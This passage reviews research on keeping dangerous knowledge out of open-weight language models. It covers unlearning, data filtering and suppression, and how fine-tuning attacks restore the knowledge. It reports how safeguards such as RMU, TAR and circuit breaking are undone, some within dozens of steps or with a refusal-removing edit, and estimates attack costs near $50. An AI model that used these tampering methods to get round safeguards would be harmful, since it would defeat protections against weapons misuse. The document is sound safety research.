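Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B for most of this work, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing in each set. One set held years of twentieth-century events, another held questions from general-knowledge exams, and a third held WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. They tried RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its score on retained subjects. The unlearning used plain text and the test used multiple choice, so that the result wouldn't depend on the form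 of the question. They then calculated:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's score on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{original model's score on those facts after the same retraining}}$$

Giving the original model the same retraining cancels out any benefit from exam practice. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the set of years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's score on retained subjects fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and retraining still brought back most of the years it was meant to forget. They also ran the test on the Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU, and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

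To check that the facts were independent, the researchers invented names with random birth years and applied the retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the best result from several training settings, and the sampling error is about five points either way. The check covers only the birthdays, so for the other sets independence depends on how the researchers chose the facts, although leakage would have to be very large to explain recovery near 90%.

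The birthday experiments also showed that the way a model learned a fact affects how easily the fact can be recovered after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was under 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, which is close to guessing, but it was still high after RMU. Fine-tuning may store facts more superficially than pretraining does, which would make them easier to remove. Many unlearning studies use facts taught by fine-tuning, so their results probably make the methods look better than they would be on dangerous knowledge, which a model learns in pretraining.

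The test can show that knowledge is hidden but can't prove that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring some facts might not restore the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. This cut its score on the hidden birthdays from 98% to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test also needs a set of separate facts, so it can't cover a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next.

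### How much fine-tuning the safeguards withstood

Developers of these methods have often reported that their models resist thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but outside testers have found them much less robust. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the August 2026 survey, finds that attackers usually undo refusal training and unlearning within dozens of fine-tuning steps. None of the methods it covers, including those designed specifically to resist tampering, has withstood more than several hundred steps against an independent team.

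Part of the gap comes from how hard testers try. Deeb and Roger attacked a model protected by RepNoise, a method that adds noise to the activations for harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. By searching more widely over training settings than they had elsewhere, they raised its score to that of the original model after the same fine-tuning. A safeguard can also stop one kind of fine-tuning and fail against another. Tamirisa and colleagues, for example, found that their own method, TAR, was vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

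Step counts are a rough measure, since a step may use one example or more than a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues listed the longest attack in each of ten earlier papers that had tried to recover biology knowledge. Four papers stopped at 20 steps or fewer, and the longest attack ran for 3,000. In some cases, an attacker needed far fewer steps than the attack ran for.

The methods that resist tampering longest tend to damage the model. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it took a lot of compute and was delicate, and because two other groups had found that it made models less fluent, harmed unrelated abilities and still struggled against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and SEAM generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. On one set of prompts, their TAR model gave harmful answers 29% of the time with no attack at all, against 7%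 for the untreated model. Both methods also protect mainly against fine-tuning, which an attacker may not need. An edit that removes refusal without any training raised the SEAM model's rate of harmful answers from 2% or less to between 73% and 96%, depending on the prompts, though the TAR model held up better.

New methods keep appearing, but their track record in 2026 looks much the same as in 2025. The August survey lists dozens of recent proposals, including pruning parts of the network and simulating attacks during training, and notes that nobody has thoroughly compared them all. It suggests training against a wider range of attacks, and running tamper-resistant training for much longer or during pretraining. But it says that methods applied after pretraining may never remove some kinds of knowledge.

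Testing on questions alone can make progress look greater than it is. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), a September paper on a new unlearning method, combines a model's biology and security accuracy on WMDP into one forget score:

$$\text{Forget Acc} = \sqrt{\frac{(\text{Bio Acc})^2 + (\text{Cyber Acc})^2}{2}}$$

By this formula, CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's score from about 55 to 27 in 2024, close to the 25 expected from guessing. But a score near chance does not show that the knowledge is gone. CUT's successor, RMU, performed about as well, and Deeb and Roger then recovered most of the knowledge it was meant to remove from Zephyr.

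### What suppression does well

Against an attacker who can only send prompts, suppression compares well with ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues compared their unfiltered model after circuit breaking with models they had trained on filtered text. Circuit breaking suppressed biology knowledge slightly better than filtering did on the Robust subset of WMDP-Bio. Filtering did slightly better on the Verified Cloze subset, where the model doesn't see the answer choices. The two methods had similarly small effects on general ability.

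Circuit breaking resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples of similar questions better than filtering did, while filtering did better on average against an automated search for attack prompts. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking could also stop a model from using a passage that contained the answer, but even harmless fine-tuning quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. The models scored little more than 50% on the full test to begin with, so there was not much knowledge to suppress, and the differences between the methods might be clearer in a larger model.

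If a company keeps its weights private, hiding the knowledge may be enough. Deeb and Roger accept this in principle, since safety may only require that information be hard to reach, but they argue that developers are bad at judging how hard it is to reach. Models trained with RMU, an unlearning method, resisted many automated attacks, but people then extracted the hazardous knowledge with conversations they wrote by hand.

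## How a model is kept ignorant

To keep a model ignorant of a subject, a developer has to filter the training data before pretraining starts, finding the relevant writing among hundreds of millions of documents and removing it without losing too much else. Unlearning, by contrast, starts with a model that already knows the subject. Testing a filter is expensive because each test requires pretraining a new model from scratch. The companies that can afford this give few details, which O'Brien and colleagues attribute to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Academic and non-profit groups have seldom had the money to run the tests.

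### Filtering whole documents

Along with the WMDP test, Li and colleagues released 24,453 scientific papers on the subjects its biology part covers and 66,360 on general biology. For their two-stage filter, O'Brien and colleagues used the first set as examples of what to remove and the second as examples of what to keep.

1. **Blocklist.** A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out technical terms from about 15,000 of the unwanted papers and then checked each term again. The researchers kept a term only if the unwanted papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. A program searches every training document for these terms, and any document with fewer than two goes straight into the training set.
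2. **Classifier.** Documents with two or more terms go to a small language model, fine-tuned to estimate the probability that a text belongs with the unwanted papers. If the estimate for any part of a document is above about 1%, the whole document is out.

The first stage only compares strings of characters, so ordinary processors can do it quickly. The classifier needs graphics cards, but it processes only the small share of documents that contain blocked terms. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 cards. Building and running the filter added 0.83% to the computation of one training run, and about half of that was used to generate text for training the classifier. Some of this added computation doesn't grow with the model, so the percentage may be smaller for larger models.

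The labelled papers were nearly all scientific articles, but the same knowledge appears online in lectures, news stories and exam questions. To broaden the classifier's training data, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that contained blocked terms.

In their main experiments, however, the researchers used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, a phase with a high proportion of scientific text. For the 500 billion tokens before that, they used the blocklist alone and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million out of 410 million. Their "strong" filter also used the blocklist alone in the last phase, where it removed 9.36% of the documents. Their "weak" filter added the classifier in that phase, which kept nearly half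 of those documents.

A blocklist on its own removes a lot of harmless text. In a test on about 30,000 labelled documents, it caught 98% of those on the unwanted subjects (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects (its precision). The list includes terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. On ordinary web pages, an even larger share of the flagged documents was probably harmless. In one version, the researchers ran all the training text through both stages and removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be on the subject. This cut the share of pretraining documents removed from 8.42% to 0.94%.

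### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with every combination of the two filters. They trained each on the same number of tokens, repeating a little of the remaining text to replace what they had removed. The table gives scores on the Verified Cloze questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on the 57-subject test of general knowledge. It also gives the average of the general knowledge test and three others, which cover everyday physical reasoning, likely continuations of everyday scenes, and predicting the last word of a passage.

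| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the last phase | Verified Cloze | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

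All four filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the biology questions. On the Robust subset, their scores fell from 43% to between 34% and 37%. Each test has only about a thousand questions, so a difference of a point or two between filters could be chance. The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of unwanted papers, and a filtered model answering from memory did little better than guessing on those.

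General ability changed little. The filter that used only the blocklist lowered the general knowledge score by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the last phase recovered nearly all of that. The highest average in the table is weak evidence of improvement, because almost all of its gain over the unfiltered model comes from a seven-point rise on the last-word test. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions moved the score on that test by a similar amount, so the test seems to be noisy.

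Two features of the experiment probably make the filter look more effective than it is. The papers it was trained on include those the question writers used, so it was unusually well matched to the test. The models were also weak. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full biology test, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with much more training, scored 72%. A stronger model might work out more from the text the filter leaves in.

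Another team's work supports this result. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic also trained classifiers to find documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those documents before pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite both studies as evidence that good document filters suppress such knowledge effectively. They also point out that both studies share a weakness, because a document filter has to keep or discard a whole document even if only a few sentences in it are unwanted.

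### Filtering words and phrases

One web page in Rathi and Radford's training data praises a greenhouse that grows vegetables in water, and mentions in passing that its clean conditions reduce the risk of illness from *E. coli* and salmonella. A medical filter that keeps or discards whole pages would have to either keep the remark about disease or lose the gardening text too. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, so they can remove only the remark.

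The forget domain was medicine, and the closest subject the models were meant to keep was biology. The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to know much about weapons, but the larger ones could learn enough medicine for a test to measure. The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.

Labelling is the hard part, since nobody has marked up the web word by word. Rathi and Radford did it in four steps.

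1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. This one came from Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.
2. Two Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones. After the researchers discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
3. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly. They then marked its neighbours too if any medical feature responded to them at all, and repeated this until nothing changed. In a phrase such as "insert the catheter", this can catch all three words instead of only the last.
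4. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a much smaller classifier, which could label the whole collection cheaply.

The small classifier reads text in both directions because the words that show whether "virus" is a medical or a computer security term often come after it. It contains two language models with 224 million weights each, one reading left to right and the other right to left, and a simple formula that combines their activations. On web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose model with 395 million weights. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score.)

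With the labels in place, the simplest way to use them is loss masking. Ordinary pretraining adds up the model's error on every token. Masking multiplies each error by a number *m* that is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here *x_t* is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it after reading the tokens before it. The model still reads the medical words but is never trained to predict them. It may still learn something about them, because it can use them to predict the ordinary words that follow. The second method, removal, prevents this by also replacing each medical token with the same meaningless placeholder, but this leaves gaps in the text.

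Token filtering has an advantage over document filtering because medical text is spread very thinly across the web. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier that Rathi and Radford built for comparison marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were. Removing them would therefore discard as much harmless text as medical text, and would leave the stray medical sentences in the other documents.

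A test of token filtering against document filtering used models with 521 million weights, trained on text from which filters of varying strictness had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Among models equally ignorant of medicine, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers.

### Measuring ignorance in lost computing power

A difference in loss on medical text means little by itself. Rathi and Radford convert it into a quantity of computing power. They ask how much less computation would have been enough to train an ordinary, unfiltered model to the same medical loss. They call the ratio the compute slowdown:

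$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

*C_f* is the computation used to train the filtered model, and *L_f* is that model's loss on medical text. *L_b* is an unfiltered model's loss on the same text, and *C_b* is the training computation at which *L_b* equals *L_f*. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation.

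The loss of an unfiltered model falls slowly as computation grows, roughly as a power of it, so that *L_b(C)* = *k* *C*^(−α) for some constants *k* and α. Putting this into the definition gives:

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{L_f(C_f)}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose α is 0.1. A filtered model whose medical loss is 1.4 times that of the unfiltered model then has a compute slowdown of about 29. If the ratio is 2.4, the slowdown is over 6,000.

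At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering produced about a 30-fold slowdown, and token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because a filtered model still improves at medicine as it grows, but more slowly than an unfiltered one.

The figure of 7,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Training computation for models like these grows roughly with the square of their size, so the smallest model in the main series took about 1/900 as much as the largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown seems to depend on extending the trend line to models smaller than any in that series. The measure also favours token filtering somewhat, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge for masking, because the filter and the test both work on the loss on medical words.

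They therefore also tested the largest models on exams and open questions. After some training in the format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing on two sets of questions from medical entrance and licensing exams. Scores in science and other subjects didn't noticeably fall, except for a slight drop in biology with token filtering. On common health questions, another model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's, or less. Document filtering harmed the answers less.

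Filtering only the last 60% of the training text is about ten times less effective than filtering from the start, so a developer can't save effort by filtering only the later, more specialised material. These experiments don't show whether a developer could instead filter at the beginning and then stop.

### Distilling, localising and suppressing

Filtering takes text away and leaves the rest of pretraining unchanged. Three other methods change the training itself.

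**Distillation** starts from a model whose knowledge a developer has already suppressed. The knowledge is often still in that model's weights, as Deeb and Roger found, but not in its answers. Distillation exploits this gap by training a second model, the student, which starts from random weights and learns only from the first model's answers. In the usual form, the student trains to lower this quantity for every position in a text:

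$$L = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The sum covers every possible next token *v*, *p_T* is the probability that the suppressed model gives it, and *p_S* is the student's. The loss is zero when the two agree everywhere. Since the suppressed model predicts poorly on the forbidden subject, the student learns to do the same, without ever having had the suppressed knowledge. Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that such a student can match a model trained only on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues tested models of no more than 500 million weights. The method also requires training a whole new model.

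**Localisation** lets the model learn the subject, but only in a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Before training, the developer reserves some of the weights. Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain changes only those weights, and after training the developer sets them to zero. Cloud and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as gradient routing, and Shilov and colleagues developed it further in 2025.

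The method's main attraction is that it may tolerate labelling mistakes. Once the reserved weights begin to handle a subject, unlabelled text on that subject may activate and train them too, so that deleting those weights also removes some of what the labels missed. Rathi and Radford describe this as a benefit the method could have in principle. A developer could also keep a copy with the reserved weights intact for vetted users, without training a second model.

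**Suppression during pretraining** uses the text that a filter has removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also took medicine as the forget domain. They removed the most medical documents from FineWeb-Edu until they had taken out 20% of its tokens, then set aside the most medical quarter of that text. The model pretrained on the remaining 80% as usual. After every 50 steps, the training program took one step on the set-aside text in the wrong direction, so that the model became worse at predicting it:

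$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta)$$

θ represents the weights, ℓ is the model's loss on the medical text, ∇ℓ is its gradient, η is the size of an ordinary training step, and *c*, usually 5, sets the strength of suppression. In practice, the optimiser (the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights) modifies this rule.

Running training backwards tends to damage a finished model, but here ordinary pretraining between the backward steps keeps repairing general ability. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate ways of suppressing the text, such as training the model to give every token equal probability, but running training backwards gave the best balance between suppressing the text and keeping general loss low.

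The table shows how much each method raised the loss on exam answers in models with about one billion weights, compared with an unfiltered model. The aim is a large increase in medicine and a small one elsewhere. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, after filtered pretraining.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
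| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Suppression during pretraining harmed medical knowledge more than either kind of filtering did. It harmed biology knowledge less than token filtering did, except in the smallest models, with 113 million weights, where it did more harm. Glarou and Jaggi also changed the settings of both methods at the largest size, which makes the trend with size harder to interpret. They mainly studied how long the ignorance lasts once someone fine-tunes the model, and there too the method did better than filtering alone.

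The result depended heavily on how the optimiser kept its running record of past gradients, which it uses to shape each new step. In a small model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 when the forward and backward steps shared one record, but by only 0.57 when they had separate records. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, on a single proxy subject, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on dangerous knowledge or at the size of a commercial model.

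### Teaching false facts

A developer could also try to fill the gap in a model's knowledge with wrong information. An attacker would then have to correct the model as well as teach it. Researchers at Anthropic changed a model's beliefs in 2025 by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, so O'Brien and colleagues had some reason to hope the method would work when they tried it with biology.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the unwanted papers in two ways. One version swapped names, numbers and technical terms for wrong ones, and was meant to seem plausible to a lay reader. The other replaced nearly everything with terms from school lessons about cells, which left the text close to nonsense. The researchers then mixed each set into the last phase of training for a strongly filtered model.

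Neither version helped much. On multiple-choice questions, the models seemed slightly slower to learn the real material afterwards. Surprisingly, the false documents raised the models' scores on other tests more often than they lowered them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar with the vocabulary of biology, which helped them pick likely answers without knowing the facts. They also think the models didn't acquire a consistent set of false beliefs because each paper was rewritten separately, so its invented facts were unrelated to those in the others.

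The experiment doesn't rule out the idea. A careful set of documents that all told the same false story might do better, and a test that models can't answer from vocabulary alone might give a different result. But such a set would take a lot of work to write, and a public model that confidently states false biology could mislead people with no bad intentions.

### Mistakes in the labels

Every method in this section except false facts requires someone to decide which text belongs to the forbidden subject, and that decision is partly arbitrary. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and neurology as medicine but excluded public health, psychiatry and pregnancy, mostly because of what their exams covered. O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP test as their definition and left open where a real developer should draw the line.

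Even with a clear definition, the labels contain errors. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the labels from the sparse autoencoder on about 11% of tokens, and those labels were themselves imperfect. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random and trained new models, the first few extra errors sharply reduced the slowdown, and further errors had progressively smaller effects. A nearly perfect filter may therefore be much better than a good one.

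A developer with a poor classifier can set it to remove anything even faintly suspicious. This removes nearly all of the forbidden text and a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. In the experiments, as the models grew, the stricter filters came closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on other text. They also made the models somewhat worse at everything, so they suit a developer with computing power to spare.

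Token filtering has an advantage when labels are rough. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and the filters were only slightly worse. They also trained a strong classifier on labels from a much weaker one, and it did better than the weaker one at labelling tokens but not documents.

Glarou and Jaggi's method makes some errors more harmful. If a filter wrongly removes a harmless document, the model only loses that document. If the document also ends up in the suppression set, training teaches the model to do badly on it. A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training text, and suppression can counteract it only if suppression's effects spread beyond the documents it uses.

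Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip past a filter might be enough to teach them a subject. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could eventually shrink as models get larger, after growing at first. Rathi and Radford also used labellers far more capable than the models they trained, but the developer of a leading model has no stronger model to do the labelling.

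### What legitimate users lose

O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of the training documents and were surprised at how little general ability suffered. They came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But their general tests could easily miss a loss in biology. They counted only four of the general-knowledge test's 57 subjects as biological, and an average over all 57 can hide a drop in any one of them.

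Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering out medical documents hardly changed the loss on exam answers in most subjects but raised it noticeably in biology. A filter for biological weapons would also affect related subjects, and the blocklist gives some idea of which ones. It contains "memory B cells" (the cells that help the body recognise an infection it has already had), "inactivated vaccine" and the name of an enzyme that laboratories use in routine DNA tests. People who work on vaccines or infectious disease are therefore the most likely to find gaps in a filtered model.

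Users may also find it hard to notice this kind of gap in a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford asked their models, which they had trained to chat but not yet to refuse medical questions, how adults usually get botulism, a rare and dangerous form of poisoning. The unfiltered model correctly answered contaminated food. One token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and another gave a confused account of cell division. The document-filtered model named food poisoning but listed the wrong germs and advised against undercooked meat. That answer is more likely to mislead someone who needs the information because it is closer to the truth.

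A company that keeps its weights can limit these losses. Like Li and colleagues, Rathi and Radford suggest giving vetted users a fully capable version. They argue that the company needn't pretrain twice, because it could teach the missing subject to a copy of the filtered model at reasonable cost, while doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. The company's advantage is presumably its data and hardware, since the task is the same. O'Brien and colleagues propose leaving the model ignorant and giving trusted users access to databases of the missing material.

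Once a developer has published an ignorant model's weights, a hospital or university that needs the model to know the missing subject has to supply that knowledge itself. Hospitals and universities may have lawful access to good text and the staff to prepare it, which many attackers lack, but a small clinic running a downloaded model on its own computer may have neither.

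## What it costs to put the knowledge back

The case for ignorance as a safeguard depends on the claim that teaching a model a missing subject takes substantial resources. Four research groups have tested this claim by acting as attackers. Each took models that had learned little about a subject and trained them further on material chosen to restore the missing ability, a method called adversarial fine-tuning. They measured progress against an unfiltered baseline, the same model trained on the full data.

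O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi each attacked text models they had filtered themselves. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) did the same with protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. These models learn to fill in hidden letters, much as text models learn to predict words. They are driving advances in biotechnology, but some could help design dangerous pathogens. Developers usually publish the weights and have preferred filtering as a safeguard. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi out of its training data.

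| Study | Largest model attacked | Missing subject | What the attacker had to match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to weapons | The baseline's score on WMDP-Bio | Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | The baseline's loss on medical text | Compared with a model unlearned with RMU, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times |
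| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights | Medicine | The baseline's loss on new medical articles | 0.10 million tokens undid document filtering; 2.09 million undid document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | The baseline's accuracy at filling in hidden amino acids | $47 to $79 of computing |

### How long the filtered text models held out

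O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest attack on a text model. They fine-tuned each model for two passes over the 24,453 WMDP biology papers, a total of 305 million tokens. The same papers had served as examples of what their filter should remove. They attacked each model four times and reported the average. Two of the attacks changed all of the model's weights, and the other two trained only a small set of added weights. Mixing in encyclopaedia text did not make the attack stronger.

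O'Brien and colleagues ran the same attack on models protected by circuit breaking and found that filtering withstood it more than ten times longer. Filtering was also the strongest safeguard in every other test of tampering except one, in which the attacker disturbs the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. That attack worked surprisingly well against filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the models could not see the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance made the models better at guessing from the choices, since it is hard to see how it could have given them any knowledge of biology.

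Two papers describe the 10,000-step result differently. O'Brien and colleagues write that their models resist 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues, citing the same experiment, write that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps. Both teams included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, but nobody worked on both studies.

The two statements would agree only if the filtered models had caught up with the baseline just as the attack ended. O'Brien and colleagues do not claim this, and in describing their results they name no step at which a filtered model caught up. Maiwald and colleagues offer no new measurement on that model. The 305 million tokens are therefore best read as the length of a test, and treating them as the amount of training needed to relearn the knowledge goes further than the original claim. Even that claim of "substantial resistance" leaves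 room for a model to have regained part of what it lacked. If the filtered models did catch up, relearning took at most 305 million tokens; otherwise it would take more, by an unknown amount.

### Harmless fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers to see how harmless fine-tuning affects each safeguard. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did no better on the biology questions than before.

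The result fits what Deeb and Roger found about unlearning. A model that has undergone circuit breaking still holds the knowledge, and almost any further training can disturb the mechanism that hides it. A filtered model has much less knowledge to uncover. Deliberate attackers can also undo circuit breaking without any text on the forbidden subject, which O'Brien and colleagues say takes exceptionally few resources.

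The protein study suggests that harmless training can still help a filtered model somewhat when the training data is close to the missing subject. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered model with 3 billion weights on laboratory measurements of how mutations change non-viral proteins. The average correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model before that model received any such training. On a separate set of viral tests, chosen to be unrelated to the training material, the same training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the training, so the filtered one remained behind.

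Part of the filtered model's weakness on viruses was probably a general weakness at judging mutations, which harmless data could repair. Wikipedia articles have much less in common with weapons-related biology than proteins have with one another. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered text model on clinical notes, or a university that uses immunology textbooks, might therefore restore more of the missing knowledge than WikiText did. A result from O'Brien and colleagues is consistent with this, since even the false biology documents they wrote raised their models' scores on some tests.

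### Why the token counts differ so widely

Glarou and Jaggi needed only 100,000 tokens to undo document filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million and still reported resistance. The attacker's task differed between the studies, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

The most important difference is the endpoint. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned on articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and stopped counting when a model predicted other PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered baseline did. The baseline was trained on educational web pages, so it was not especially good at predicting medical journal prose. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning the style of journal articles, which takes much less text than learning medicine. An exam on particular facts, such as WMDP-Bio, should be harder to pass this way.

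Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. They continued the attack on their two largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining text, long after every model had matched the baseline on PubMed. The model that underwent suppression during pretraining still did worse on medical exam answers than the model that had only document filtering. By the end, however, it no longer did worse on those exams than the model with token filtering.

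The attackers also differed in how hard they tried. For each model, Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that reached the target with the fewest tokens, and Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate (the size of each training step) in a similar way. O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks as well as they could but expect other attacks to do better, so a more skilful attacker might need less training than they report.

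O'Brien and colleagues found document filtering over ten times as durable as circuit breaking, while Rathi and Radford found it only 1.5 times as durable as RMU. Differences in subject and filter probably explain the gap. Document filtering misses many of the medical remarks scattered across the web. Weapons-related biology is more concentrated in specialist papers, which O'Brien and colleagues' strict blocklist was well suited to catch. Token removal targets the scattered remarks directly, which may be why it lasted much longer than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's models.

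That advantage is smaller in Glarou and Jaggi's work, though both teams used medicine as the subject. In their 1-billion-weight model, token removal took about twice as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's ratios imply a factor of nearly nine at 1.8 billion weights. The teams also used different filter strictness and different optimisers, and either might matter as much as the difference in size. Until someone repeats the comparison under the same conditions, the figure of 13 in the table is safer to read as showing the direction of the difference than as a general rule.

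In protein data, one token is a single amino acid, so token counts for protein and English cannot be compared.

Filtering also seems better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 1.7 billion weights, both built by another team, which had removed toxic and harmful writing from the training text of one. After about 1,200 steps of training on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. They argue that a model needs no precise information to be rude or compliant, so it has little to learn. A specialist fact, however, may appear in only a few training documents, and a model that never saw them cannot work it out from its general knowledge of language.

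A model's score before an attack is a poor guide to how long it will resist. Rathi and Radford's RMU models started with a much higher loss on medical text than their filtered models, but the RMU models' loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. Glarou and Jaggi saw the same with models of 521 million weights. Filtering followed by RMU raised the loss on medical exam answers by 5.10, slightly more than the 4.79 for filtering with suppression during pretraining. But filtering followed by RMU took 160,000 tokens to undo, compared with almost 1.6 million for filtering with suppression.

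A more extreme example is the small model in which ordinary training and suppression shared one record of past gradients. Its medical loss rose by 10.99, against 0.47 when the records were separate, yet the two models took almost the same amount of fine-tuning to restore. Nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps, so a developer who looked only at the loss before fine-tuning would have chosen the wrong model.

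### What the computing costs

For an attacker, the number of tokens matters mostly through the bill. A standard estimate is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. If *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, the price is roughly:

$$\text{price} = \frac{6ND}{uF} \times p$$

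Here *F* is the top speed of a graphics card, *u* is the fraction of that speed the training achieves, and *p* is the rental price per unit of time.

O'Brien and colleagues' attack trains a model with 6.9 billion parameters (*N*) on 305 million tokens (*D*), which takes about 12.6 billion billion operations. Maiwald and colleagues assume that a card has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and, conservatively, reaches 34% of it in practice. At that rate, the attack would take 10.4 hours on one card and cost about $52 at $5 an hour.

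Maiwald and colleagues reached nearly the same answer a different way. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two cards, or about 34 card-hours. Divided among four runs, that is 8.5 card-hours each. A run that changes all the weights takes more card-hours than one that trains only a small added set, so Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full run takes about 10 card-hours and costs $50. If the 17 hours covered only one run, it would cost $170, but the calculation from the number of weights and tokens supports the lower figure.

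Pretraining one of these models took 15,632 card-hours, about 1,500 times as many as the attack. O'Brien and colleagues paid $476,000 for the computing for all their pretraining runs. By the same formula, the fine-tuning that undid Glarou and Jaggi's most resistant model would take one card less than a minute.

Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery more directly. They trained protein models based on ESM-2, a widely used family, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on 315 billion tokens. They filtered the training data to remove either all viral proteins or narrower groups, such as proteins from viruses that infect humans. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of the viral proteins, about 4.8% of all sequences. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their predictions of hidden letters in other proteins almost unchanged.

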